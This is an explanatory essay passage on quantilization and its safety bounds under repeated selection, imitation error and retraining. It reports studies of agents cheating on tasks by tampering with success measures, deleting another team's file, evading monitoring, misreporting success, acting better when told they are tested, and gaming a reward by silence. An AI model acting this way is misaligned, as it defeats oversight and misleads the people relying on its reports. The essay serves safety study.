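Suppose human drivers cause a serious crash on one trip in 100,000. A quantilizer that selects whole trips with p = 0.01 could cause one on up to one trip in 1,000. A fleet that makes a million trips a day could then have up to 1,000 crashes a day instead of ten.

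Operators can lower the base cost by removing harmful demonstrations before they rank the rest. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 demonstrations do harm at a cost of 100 each, so the bound is 10 at p = 0.1. If a reviewer finds and removes nine of them, the base cost falls to 100/991, or about 0.1, and the bound falls to about 1. Without the review, the operators would have to set p = 1, which means no selection, to get a bound that low. The reviewer's accuracy does matter, because any harm the reviewer misses stays in the base distribution, where the scorer may rank it first. For example, a scorer that counts orders would give a high score to a salesperson who falsifies them.

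### Demonstrations outside their original circumstances

Some demonstrations were safe only because of the circumstances. Suppose hospital doctors write a wrong prescription 1% of the time, and a pharmacist catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. Patients get the wrong drug 0.01% of the time, and the bound for a quantilizer with p = 0.1 is 0.1%. If another hospital uses the same recorded prescriptions as its base distribution but has no pharmacist, the base cost is 1% and the bound is 10%. The first hospital's safety record understates the second's base cost because it includes the pharmacist's corrections.

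Recordings also can't adapt to changes. Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded routes for a warehouse robot, then moves the shelves so that 300 of the routes cross a walkway. Replaying a random route now endangers people 30% of the time. At p = 0.1 the bound is ten times that, which is over 100%, so it allows the quantilizer to choose a dangerous route every time. A worker steering the robot live would go around the walkway. The base distribution to trust is therefore what people would do in the agent's present situation. Operators can record new demonstrations whenever the situation changes, or they can train an imitator that responds to what it observes, though the imitator will make errors of its own.

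### A uniform base distribution

A base distribution doesn't have to come from people. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent, for instance, treats every state as equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that a uniform base like this gives little protection against an agent that seeks power, meaning one that moves to states from which it can still reach many outcomes.

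They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Staying alive counts as seeking power because it leaves two endings open. If a utility function gives the endings three different values, there are six ways to arrange those values. Dying ranks first in two arrangements, second in two and last in two. When each ending has a base probability of one third, a quantilizer's chance of dying is:

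| Rank of dying | p = 1/3 (maximizer) | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (no selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Second | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Last | 0% | 0% | 33% |

At p = 0.5, survival is the more likely result in four of the six arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker retargetable if rearranging the utilities can switch it from favouring one set of outcomes to favouring another. They prove that a decision-maker retargetable towards the larger set favours it under most arrangements. The result covers maximizers, agents that choose at random, and quantilizers with a uniform base.

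The quantilizer gets this tendency from its base distribution. The chance of survival, averaged over the six arrangements, is two thirds at every p, the same as without selection. If 999 of 1,000 equally likely endings required survival, the average would be 99.9%.

The theorem weights every rearrangement of a utility function equally, so it doesn't establish how often the utility functions that developers write would favour power. It also depends on the base distribution being uniform. If people seize extra resources in 0.1% of cases, a quantilizer that selects from their behaviour with p = 0.1 seizes them in at most 1% of cases, whatever its utility function. No rearrangement can make seizing resources more likely than not seizing them, so this quantilizer isn't retargetable towards seizing resources.

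### Current AI models as the base

In practice, the base distribution is more likely to be an AI model than a uniform distribution. If operators select from an agent's own attempts at a task, the base cost is the harm the agent does without selection.

One measure of this harm comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Dividing each rate by p gives the highest rate that selection could produce:

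| Base model | Rate without selection | Limit at p = 0.5 | Limit at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A flawed scorer could easily come close to these limits. Some of the cheating in Gray Swan's test is tampering with whatever measures success, and such runs tend to score high. Cheating can also harm other people. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

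An average over scenarios can hide a much higher rate in one of them. For example, an average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. With p = 0.1, selection could make it cheat in every run of that scenario, although the average would rise only to 4%. The estimates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, another model with a rate of 4.1%, so its limit at p = 0.1 could be from 12% to 78%.

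An agent's cheating rate in test scenarios may differ from its rate in ordinary use. The test rate would be too high if the tests include temptations to cheat that everyday tasks lack, as they often do. But an agent may also behave better when it sees signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which a line added to one scenario's prompt said that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. At p = 0.1, the lower rate would limit the quantilizer's cheating rate to 70%, while the higher one would give no guarantee.

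Data from real use avoid this problem but are harder to label. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% and of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. If a company's own tasks had the same base rates, selection with p = 0.1 could raise each to 20%. These behaviours differ from the ones in Gray Swan's test, so the two sets of figures can't be used to check each other. Automated labelling can also miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to detect cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If such a monitor finds a behaviour in 2% of sessions but misses half the cases, the true rate is 4% and the correct limit at p = 0.1 is 40%.

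### How selection amplifies an imitator's errors

A learned imitator of careful people can be unsafe even if the people never do harm. If the imitator gives probability e to harmful actions that no human takes, the quantilizer can raise that to e/p. With e at 0.1%, harmful actions can make up 1% of what the quantilizer does at p = 0.1, 10% at p = 0.01 and 100% at p = 0.001. The human base cost is zero, so a cost bound calculated from it would also be zero.

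A general bound needs a measure of how badly the imitator matches the human distribution. Write γ̂ for the imitator and γ for the humans. The total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of actions. It equals the imitator's total excess probability, added up over all the actions that it takes more often than humans do. If no action costs more than c<sub>max</sub>, this excess adds at most δ × c<sub>max</sub> to the expected cost. Actions that the imitator takes less often than humans can only lower the cost, because no cost is negative. Applying the cost bound with γ̂ as the base then gives:

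$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \hat{Q}_p}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)] \;+\; \delta\,c_{\max}\Big)$$

Here Q̂<sub>p</sub> is the quantilizer that selects from the imitator. In the example with a base cost of 1 and a maximum cost of 100, the bound at p = 0.1 is 10 for a perfect imitator, 11 if δ is 0.1%, and 20 if δ is 1%. If δ is 10%, the bound is 110, which is useless because no action costs more than 100.

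For rare disasters, the imitator's error can add far more expected cost than the humans' own mistakes. If people cause a disaster with a cost of 10,000 once in a million actions, their base cost is 0.01 per action. An imitator with δ = 0.1% might cause the disaster in an additional 0.1% of actions, which adds 10 per action, a thousand times the human base cost. If there is no maximum cost, a limit on δ does not bound the expected cost.

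### Why a low training loss is not enough

Developers usually train an imitator γ̂ to minimize the average of −ln γ̂(a) over human actions. This loss is lowest when the imitator matches the human distribution γ exactly, and otherwise exceeds that minimum by the KL divergence D(γ‖γ̂), which is also an average over human actions. An action that no human takes doesn't appear in that average, so giving it some probability raises the loss only by leaving less for the actions humans do take.

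An otherwise perfect imitator that assigns 0.1% of its probability to harmful actions that humans never take has an excess loss of −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. More generally, an imitator with excess loss k assigns a probability of at most 1 − exp(−k) to actions that humans never take, which is about k when k is small. After selection, this limit rises to about k/p.

This guarantee would be useful if we could make k tiny and measure it, but both are hard. Keeping the probability of such actions below one in a million at p = 0.1 would require a k of about 0.0000001 nats per complete action. A language model writes an action as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its losses add up across the tokens. An excess of only 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and a model with that much excess loss could put 63% of its probability on sequences that no human would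 produce.

Developers also don't know the minimum loss, because they don't know how variable human behaviour is. A model's loss might come entirely from that variation, or partly from the model's errors. Even if developers knew the minimum, measuring the model's average loss to within 0.0000001 nats would take about 100 trillion test examples, assuming the loss varied between examples with a standard deviation of 1 nat.

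A better test is to run the imitator without selection and count the harm. The cost bound holds exactly when the imitator's distribution, γ̂, is the base distribution, so the imitator doesn't have to be accurate as long as its expected cost is low. About 30 million harmless runs would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 10 million does harm. Selection at p = 0.1 could then cause harm in at most one run in a million. The operators would need to detect harm automatically. Records of human accidents can't replace these runs.

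An error rate of 0.1% may be tolerable without selection, but selection becomes dangerous if the scorer happens to favour the errors. Scorers usually learn from human actions too, so their ratings of actions that humans never take are often little better than guesses, and some will be too high.

### Behaviour that an imitator can't rule out

More data and a better learning algorithm should reduce an imitator's errors, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even an ideal learner would make an important kind of error. They analyse an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward, with a limit on its KL divergence from a Bayesian imitator. The imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, giving simpler ones more weight. It adjusts the weights as data arrive and predicts with the weighted mixture.

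Some events have never happened, such as the agent's first chance to email the White House. For any such event and any hypothesis about the demonstrators, there is another hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts that the demonstrators will maximize the agent's reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits of program code, the switching hypothesis starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. That ratio stays the same until the event happens, because both hypotheses fit the earlier data equally well.

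Cohen and colleagues conclude that, once the event has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits over its whole lifetime. Δ is the length of a description of the agent's utility function, the event and one further number, plus a small constant. A utility function that just adds up rewards has a very short description, so Δ can be small if the event is also simple to describe. Such a policy can exist even if the demonstrators would never behave as it does.

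More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. In any environment, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis and can't run on a real computer. They therefore looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model wrote the student's lines. The agent earned reward when a second model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or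 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the rating was neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each time. Starting this pattern used much of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little, because the base model predicts more silence after several empty lines. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could keep up the silence and also changed the line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

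As judge, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. The agent had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment supports the claim that an agent kept close to an imitator can still behave in simple, untypical ways. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence would be simple whatever reward it earned.

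### From KL penalties to a 1/p cap

The first part of the argument applies unchanged to quantilizers, because the leftover probability belongs to the imitator and is there whatever method selects from it. Staying close to the imitator also doesn't mean staying close to the humans. If the imitator takes some action 1% of the time and humans never take it, the ratio of the imitator's probability to the humans' is infinite before any selection.

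The amplification is much weaker under a 1/p cap. Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so the imitator's probability of switching to reward-seeking behaviour is about one in a million. A KL budget of 20 bits (13.9 nats) allows an agent to switch every time, whereas a quantilizer with p = 0.1 switches at most once in 100,000 times. This assumes that the quantilizer selects a complete course of action once, rather than again at every step. A budget of 10 nats, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, corresponds to a quantilizer with p of about 1/22,000, which is far stricter than selecting from the top tenth.

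Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as an alternative to the Bayesian one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks a human for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the hypotheses it considers, then with high probability it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators.

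An imitator that never gives an action more probability than the human does also restores the quantilizer's cost bound. The quantilizer keeps the imitator's probability for the highest-scoring actions, up to a total of p, and divides it by p, so no action becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it is for the human. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, but if they total less than p, the quantilizer has to ask for help. Reaching p is difficult for long courses of action. If the hypotheses agree on 99% of the probability at each step, the total falls below 0.1 after about 230 steps.

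Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the need for help fades over time, but nobody can yet run the method at a realistic scale. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the one hypothesis that matters.

### The limited-bits objection

A sceptic may object that a quantilizer is safe only because it is a weak optimizer. Keeping the top fraction p of a distribution takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for the top tenth and about 10 bits for the top thousandth. On this view, a quantilizer that used enough bits to be useful would also be dangerous.

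The objection is right that the cap applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If researchers find a cure in one attempt in a million, a quantilizer that selects from their attempts with p = 0.1 finds it in at most one attempt in 100,000. Making the cure certain would take about 20 bits of selection, and that much selection could also make a one-in-a-million disaster certain.

The protection comes from the quantilizer's limit on how much more likely it can make each action, not from the number of bits. A KL limit restricts only an average, so other policies with the same 3.3 bits of KL divergence can make a rare event thousands of times more common than a quantilizer can.

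The count also leaves out the selection already built into the base distribution. There are about 2<sup>475</sup> possible 100-character texts made of 26 letters and a space. Claude Shannon estimated that written English carries roughly one bit per character, so a base distribution of human sentences already narrows the choice by about 375 bits compared with random typing. Another 3.3 bits can then be enough to get a good sentence instead of an ordinary one.

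A small number of bits of selection is no evidence of safety when the base distribution comes from a powerful AI system. If that system would carry out a harmful plan one time in ten, 3.3 bits are enough to make the plan certain.

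## What happens when selection is repeated?

When a quantilizer selects more than once, its bits of selection add up and its reweighting factors multiply. Two selections can make a combination of actions up to 1/p² times as likely as under the base distribution, and n selections up to 1/p<sup>n</sup> times.

Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each game, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution makes every number equally likely. A quantilizer with p = 1/8 can treat the games jointly and draw from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Or it can draw from the best eighth of numbers in each game separately, so that both numbers are at least 0.875.

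Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair 1 time in 64. Joint selection raises that to 1 time in 8, an increase by a factor of 8. Separate selection produces such a pair every time, an increase by a factor of 64.

Separate selection also has a higher average total score, 1.875 instead of 1.667. But operators who are willing to accept a factor of 64 could select pairs jointly with p = 1/64 and get an average of 1.882. By Taylor's optimality theorem, joint selection always has the highest expected score for a given largest factor.

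### Selecting at each step or once for the whole sequence

The same multiplication applies when each choice depends on earlier ones. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so:

$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_n)} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Q(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{\gamma(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p^n}$$

With p = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a sequence of choices can become at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one million, times as likely. A sequence that humans follow once in a million attempts could become almost certain, although no single choice became more than twice as likely. The limit grows with the length of the sequence. If a language model writes 1,000 tokens and a scorer removes only the worst tenth of the probability at each one, the limit for the whole text is more than 10<sup>45</sup>.

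The factor stays at 1/p only if the quantilizer makes a single selection that covers the complete course of action. For a task with many steps, Carey therefore defines an action as an entire policy and scores it by the total reward for the episode.

This protection makes selection much less useful. The table compares four ways to play 20 rounds of Taylor's number game:

| Method | Average total score | Largest factor for a sequence |
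|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10.0 | 1 |
| Each round separately, p = 0.89 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Whole sequences, p = 0.1 | 12.3 | 10 |
| Each round separately, p = 0.1 | 19.0 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

Over 2,000 rounds, selecting whole sequences with p = 0.1 would raise the average score per round only from 0.50 to 0.51. High and low scores largely cancel out in a long sequence, so even the best tenth of sequences are close to average. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to select at every step.

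In some tasks, an agent can act for many steps but select only once. The quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues does this by picking a state and staying there. In their grid experiment, its observed reward was similar to that of Q-learning.

### Costs that add up

Separate selection is still acceptable if the total harm is the sum of the harm done in each of several independent games. The cost bound then applies to each game, and adding up the games gives:

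$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t(a_t)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t(a_t)\Big]$$

The factor stays at 1/p however many times selection is repeated. If staff mishandle one customer request in 1,000, they mishandle 10 out of 10,000 on average. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 that selects separately for each request mishandles at most 100 on average.

The chance of mishandling both of two particular requests can still rise by a factor of 100, from one in a million to one in 10,000. This matters only if the second mistake does more harm than it would have done alone, for example because the company has only one employee who can repair mistakes and that person can't handle two at once.

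Taylor asked whether some condition on costs could permit separate selection without assuming that every cost is additive. One such condition is that the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k decisions in independent games. By the arithmetic above, separate selection then multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/p<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.1, harms that require two particular decisions to go wrong together can become up to 100 times as common, however many decisions the agent makes.

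The games also have to be independent, meaning that one choice must not change the situation the agent faces in the next. Suppose a driver chooses every few seconds between going slightly faster and slightly slower, and humans choose each equally often. A quantilizer with p = 0.5 and a scorer that rewards speed will accelerate every time. After ten choices, the car has reached a speed that human drivers would reach only once in 1,024 attempts. Twice the human accident rate is therefore not a valid bound on the quantilizer's accident rate, because humans almost never drive in that situation.

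### Harm from a pattern of ordinary trades

Taylor gave an example in which every action is ordinary and only the pattern does harm. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer writes a 0 to a file whenever the system buys and a 1 whenever it sells. After a million minutes, that computer runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI system, running the file starts that system.

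Each trade in this sequence is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet random trading would produce the exact sequence with probability 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. An operator who assumed that costs add up across trades would still conclude that the trading system can do at most twice the harm of random trading.

Taylor doesn't expect separate selection to produce such a program. The scorer would have to favour buying and selling in exactly the right order, which an ordinary flaw wouldn't make it do. The example proves only that assuming additive costs can be very dangerous.

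Simpler patterns are easier to produce by accident. If the scorer slightly prefers selling, a quantilizer that chooses each minute's trade with p = 0.5 sells every minute, and a long enough run of sales could push down the price of a thinly traded share. Random trading produces 20 sales in a row about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chose complete 20-minute sequences with p = 0.5 would produce that run at most about twice in a million.

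### Limiting how often each state occurs

Kosoy's 2018 extension of quantilization handles cases like the accelerating car, where actions change later situations. It models the task as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. The unknown harm is a non-negative penalty for each state, and penalties add up over time.

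Kosoy compares how often a policy visits each state with how often the base policy does. Write ρ<sub>π</sub>(s) for the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with less weight on the distant future, and ρ<sub>γ</sub>(s) for the base policy's share. If R(s) is the reward the scorer assigns to a state and k is its average overestimate over the base policy's visits, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes:

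$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; k\,\max_{s}\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_\gamma(s)}$$

The subtracted term corresponds to the k/p deduction for a single selection. The largest ratio replaces 1/p and covers the whole course of events rather than one step. If human drivers spend 0.1% of their time above 150 km/h, a policy whose largest ratio is 10 spends at most 1% of its time above that speed, however many small accelerations it makes.

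The agent can't just keep the best fraction of states, since it may have to pass through bad states to reach good ones. Kosoy proved that the best policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time, although it may have to be random where an ordinary optimal policy wouldn't. Linear programming can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

To run this calculation, operators need to know the transition probabilities, the starting situation and how often the base policy visits each state. Kosoy left tasks with unknown transition probabilities for later work. Each state must also record everything the harm depends on. In Taylor's trading example, a state would have to include the contents of the file, which by the end could be any of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings. If a state included only the share price and the system's holdings, Kosoy's method would miss the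 harmful pattern.

### Filtering each generation's output

Selection also repeats when developers train a model on the best outputs of its predecessor. Suppose they keep the top tenth of human demonstrations, train a model that copies these exactly, and then repeat the process twice, each time using the latest model's output. Each round can make an action up to 10 times as likely, so the third model can be up to 1,000 times as likely as the original humans to take it. An action that humans take once in 100,000 attempts could then occur in 1% of the third model's attempts.

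If the developers use the same scorer throughout, selecting the top tenth three times is equivalent to selecting the top thousandth once. The scorer's errors don't average out over the rounds. Demonstrations that exploit the scoring bug make up 2% of the original set, 20% of the first selection and all of the second.

The cross-entropy method deliberately repeats selection to search for the best solution. It samples possible solutions, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the highest-scoring percentage, and repeats. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that this doesn't maximize the average score when scores are noisy. Suppose half of all attempts use a method that always scores 10, and the other half use one that scores 20 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The top tenth consists entirely of lucky attempts with the second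 method, so the next generation uses only that method, which scores 4 on average.

People can also do the selecting without intending to train a model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image services that offer several pictures and let the user pick one. The chosen pictures then become training data. Picking one of K pictures multiplies any picture's probability by less than K. Each round multiplies this limit by K, so with four pictures it is 4 after one round and 1,024 after five.

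As K grows, t rounds of this process become equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so each extra round weakens the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on a model that generates small images of ten kinds of object. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. They then used the classifier's confidence in its top prediction as the score. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became more unequal with each round.

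Retraining without selection usually has no such effect. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' unfiltered output. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since keeping all the output means p = 1, and a factor of 1 stays at 1 after any number of rounds.

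The results changed when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the initial model's. Traits then reliably grew stronger if each round continued from the previous model's weights, but mostly didn't if each round restarted from the initial model.

### Correcting the scorer between rounds

Developers often retrain the scorer on the newest outputs, which should remove errors that the model has begun to exploit. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can instead reinforce these errors. The model's outputs determine the scorer's next training set, so a model that keeps producing overrated answers also affects how the scorer later rates them. In the paper's small simulations, reinforcement was especially likely when the scorer was too simple to represent what people value.

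A correction to the scorer was tested on a small language model over 500 rounds, each of which chose the best of eight answers. Each round multiplies the cost bound by eight, so the bound after 500 rounds is 8^500, which is too large to be useful, and safety depends on the scorer. The correction lowers the score of an answer that the scorer overrates, and lowers it more if training on that answer would change the scorer more. On 817 test questions, a judge preferred the corrected model in 63% of comparisons that weren't ties, but this version of the correction needs access to the true preferences. Another version, which infers overrating from how scores changed between the last two scorers, won only 55%.

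Sampling more answers per round can make the training data worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses models that train on their own solutions to maths problems after an imperfect checker has approved them. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of accepted solutions are then wrong for a problem the model solves half the time, but 91% are wrong for a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Eight attempts at the harder problem produce an accepted solution only 8% of the time, while 256 attempts produce one 94% of the time. Taking more samples therefore mostly adds hard problems with wrong solutions, and the next model trains on them.

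### Mixing in original data

Developers can stop the factors from multiplying by selecting from fresh human demonstrations in every round. If that is too expensive, they can add some original human data to each generation's training set. Let s be the share of training data that comes from selected model output, with the rest coming from the original base distribution. If no reweighting factor in one generation exceeds M, none in the next exceeds (1 − s) + sM/p. When s is less than p, this limit never rises above:

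$$\frac{1-s}{1-s/p}$$

For p = 0.1, the limit is 1.9 if 5% of the data is selected output and 9.1 if 9% is. At 10% or more, it grows without bound, reaching about 140 after three rounds if half the data is selected output. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on KL divergence that matches this formula, with K in place of 1/p. These are worst cases, and their image model kept roughly equal proportions of all ten classes when a third of its training data was selected output.

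*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally sharp contrast between training a similar image model only on selected output and training it mostly on real images. Over 20 rounds of training only on selected output, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set was real images, all ten classes stayed near their original shares, whichever class the users initially preferred.

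*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human* (2025) proves that repeated selection still converges when raters disagree and make random errors, provided the share of reference data is large enough.

Original data limits how far a bad selection can go, but it doesn't make the selection good. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's service. If their choices are negatively correlated with what real users want, the rival's model may stop improving or get worse, and adding real data doesn't guarantee that it won't. Alternating between imitation and optimization gives no guarantee either, because it can end in always taking one fixed action, according to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*.

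### Many copies of one system

A thousand copies that each select once resemble one system that selects a thousand times. Suppose human traders at 100 desks each sell a particular stock in 10% of hours, independently of one another, and the price collapses if more than half of the desks sell in the same hour. This practically never happens. If every desk instead uses a quantilizer with p = 0.1 and the same faulty scorer, all 100 can sell in every hour. Each desk is still within its own bound, because it sells no more than 10 times as often as a human trader would. A test of one quantilizer among 99 human traders would have found almost no added risk.

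The cost bound doesn't cover this harm because the cost of a sale depends on what the other desks do. To apply the bound, operators would have to select one joint plan for all the desks. The factor would then be 1/p again. But competing firms are unlikely to hand their decisions to a shared selector, and the benefit per desk would be as small as the benefit per round in a long sequence.

A looser cut-off also helps when the danger depends on how many copies act alike. With p = 0.25, each desk sells in at most 40% of hours. If the desks draw independently, more than half of them sell together in about 2% of hours.

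### When people adapt to the selection

An action's cost can also change when other people notice that it has become more common. Suppose bank clerks approve 1% of payment requests without a confirming phone call, and one in 1,000 of those payments is fraudulent. The base rate of fraud from skipped calls is then 0.001% of requests, so a quantilizer with p = 0.1 should keep the rate to at most 0.01%. If it skips the call for 10% of requests, fraudsters may learn which requests get through and send more of them. If 30% of the payments approved without a call are then fraudulent, the rate is 3% of requests, or 300 times the supposed limit.

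The bound holds again if the operators use the action's cost after fraudsters adapt. The base rate is then 1% × 30% = 0.3%, and the bound is ten times that, or 3%. But the records of the clerks' work don't contain the 30% figure, because nobody had a reason to exploit a shortcut that clerks took so rarely.

Users' standards can shift too. In the model of Wei, Xie and colleagues, people gradually come to prefer whatever the system shows them. Without real data in the training set, the system can end up producing a single kind of output, with users who want exactly that. Those users would report no loss of variety, although the original users would have considered the loss serious. The cost function is fixed in advance only if the operators keep judging outputs by the original users' preferences.

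## Does a network trained on the selected demonstrations stay within the bound?

The cost bound covers a system that replays the selected demonstrations, but not a network trained on them. If a company keeps 100 recordings and replays one at random, the system can only do what somebody did in one of them. A network trained on the same recordings also has to act in situations that none of them covers, and it can give probability to actions outside the base distribution.

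Developers often train a network on the selected demonstrations anyway, because a recording can't respond to new situations. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a version of this for language models, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers discard a model's incorrect solutions and train on the rest. This often performs nearly as well as stronger reinforcement-learning methods.

A weaker bound survives if the network stays close to an exact quantilizer. Write Q̃<sub>p</sub> for the network's distribution, δ for its total variation distance from the exact quantilizer, and c<sub>max</sub> for the highest cost of any action. Then:

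$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \tilde{Q}_p}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)] \;+\; \delta\,c_{\max}$$

With a base cost of 1, a maximum cost of 100 and p = 0.1, a δ of 1% raises the bound from 10 to 11 when the network is trained on demonstrations that have already been selected. The same δ raises the bound to 20 when the quantilizer selects from an imperfect imitator, because selection multiplies the imitator's errors by ten.

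The drawback is that δ can now depend on the scorer, because the scorer determines which demonstrations the network learns from. A bad scorer can therefore affect what the network does when it departs from those demonstrations. A strict cut-off also leaves the network little to learn from, since the top hundredth of 1,000 demonstrations is only ten.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested trained quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately wrong scorer. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finish line on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The third task is Video Pinball, the game with the bumper loophole.

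| Task | Recordings | What the scorer rewards | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right at each moment | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward at the ankle | Distance covered plus time before falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, made the Hopper recordings with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. He ranked the recordings with the wrong scorer and trained networks on the top fraction to predict the player's inputs. For comparison, he trained an imitator on all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximize the wrong score.

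His description of the methods gives values of p from 0.125 to 0.5, but he reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. At p = 0.01, the networks trained on about 38 recordings from Hopper, nine from Mountain Car and fewer than four from Video Pinball.

The maximizing agents earned high scores but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance in all three tasks.

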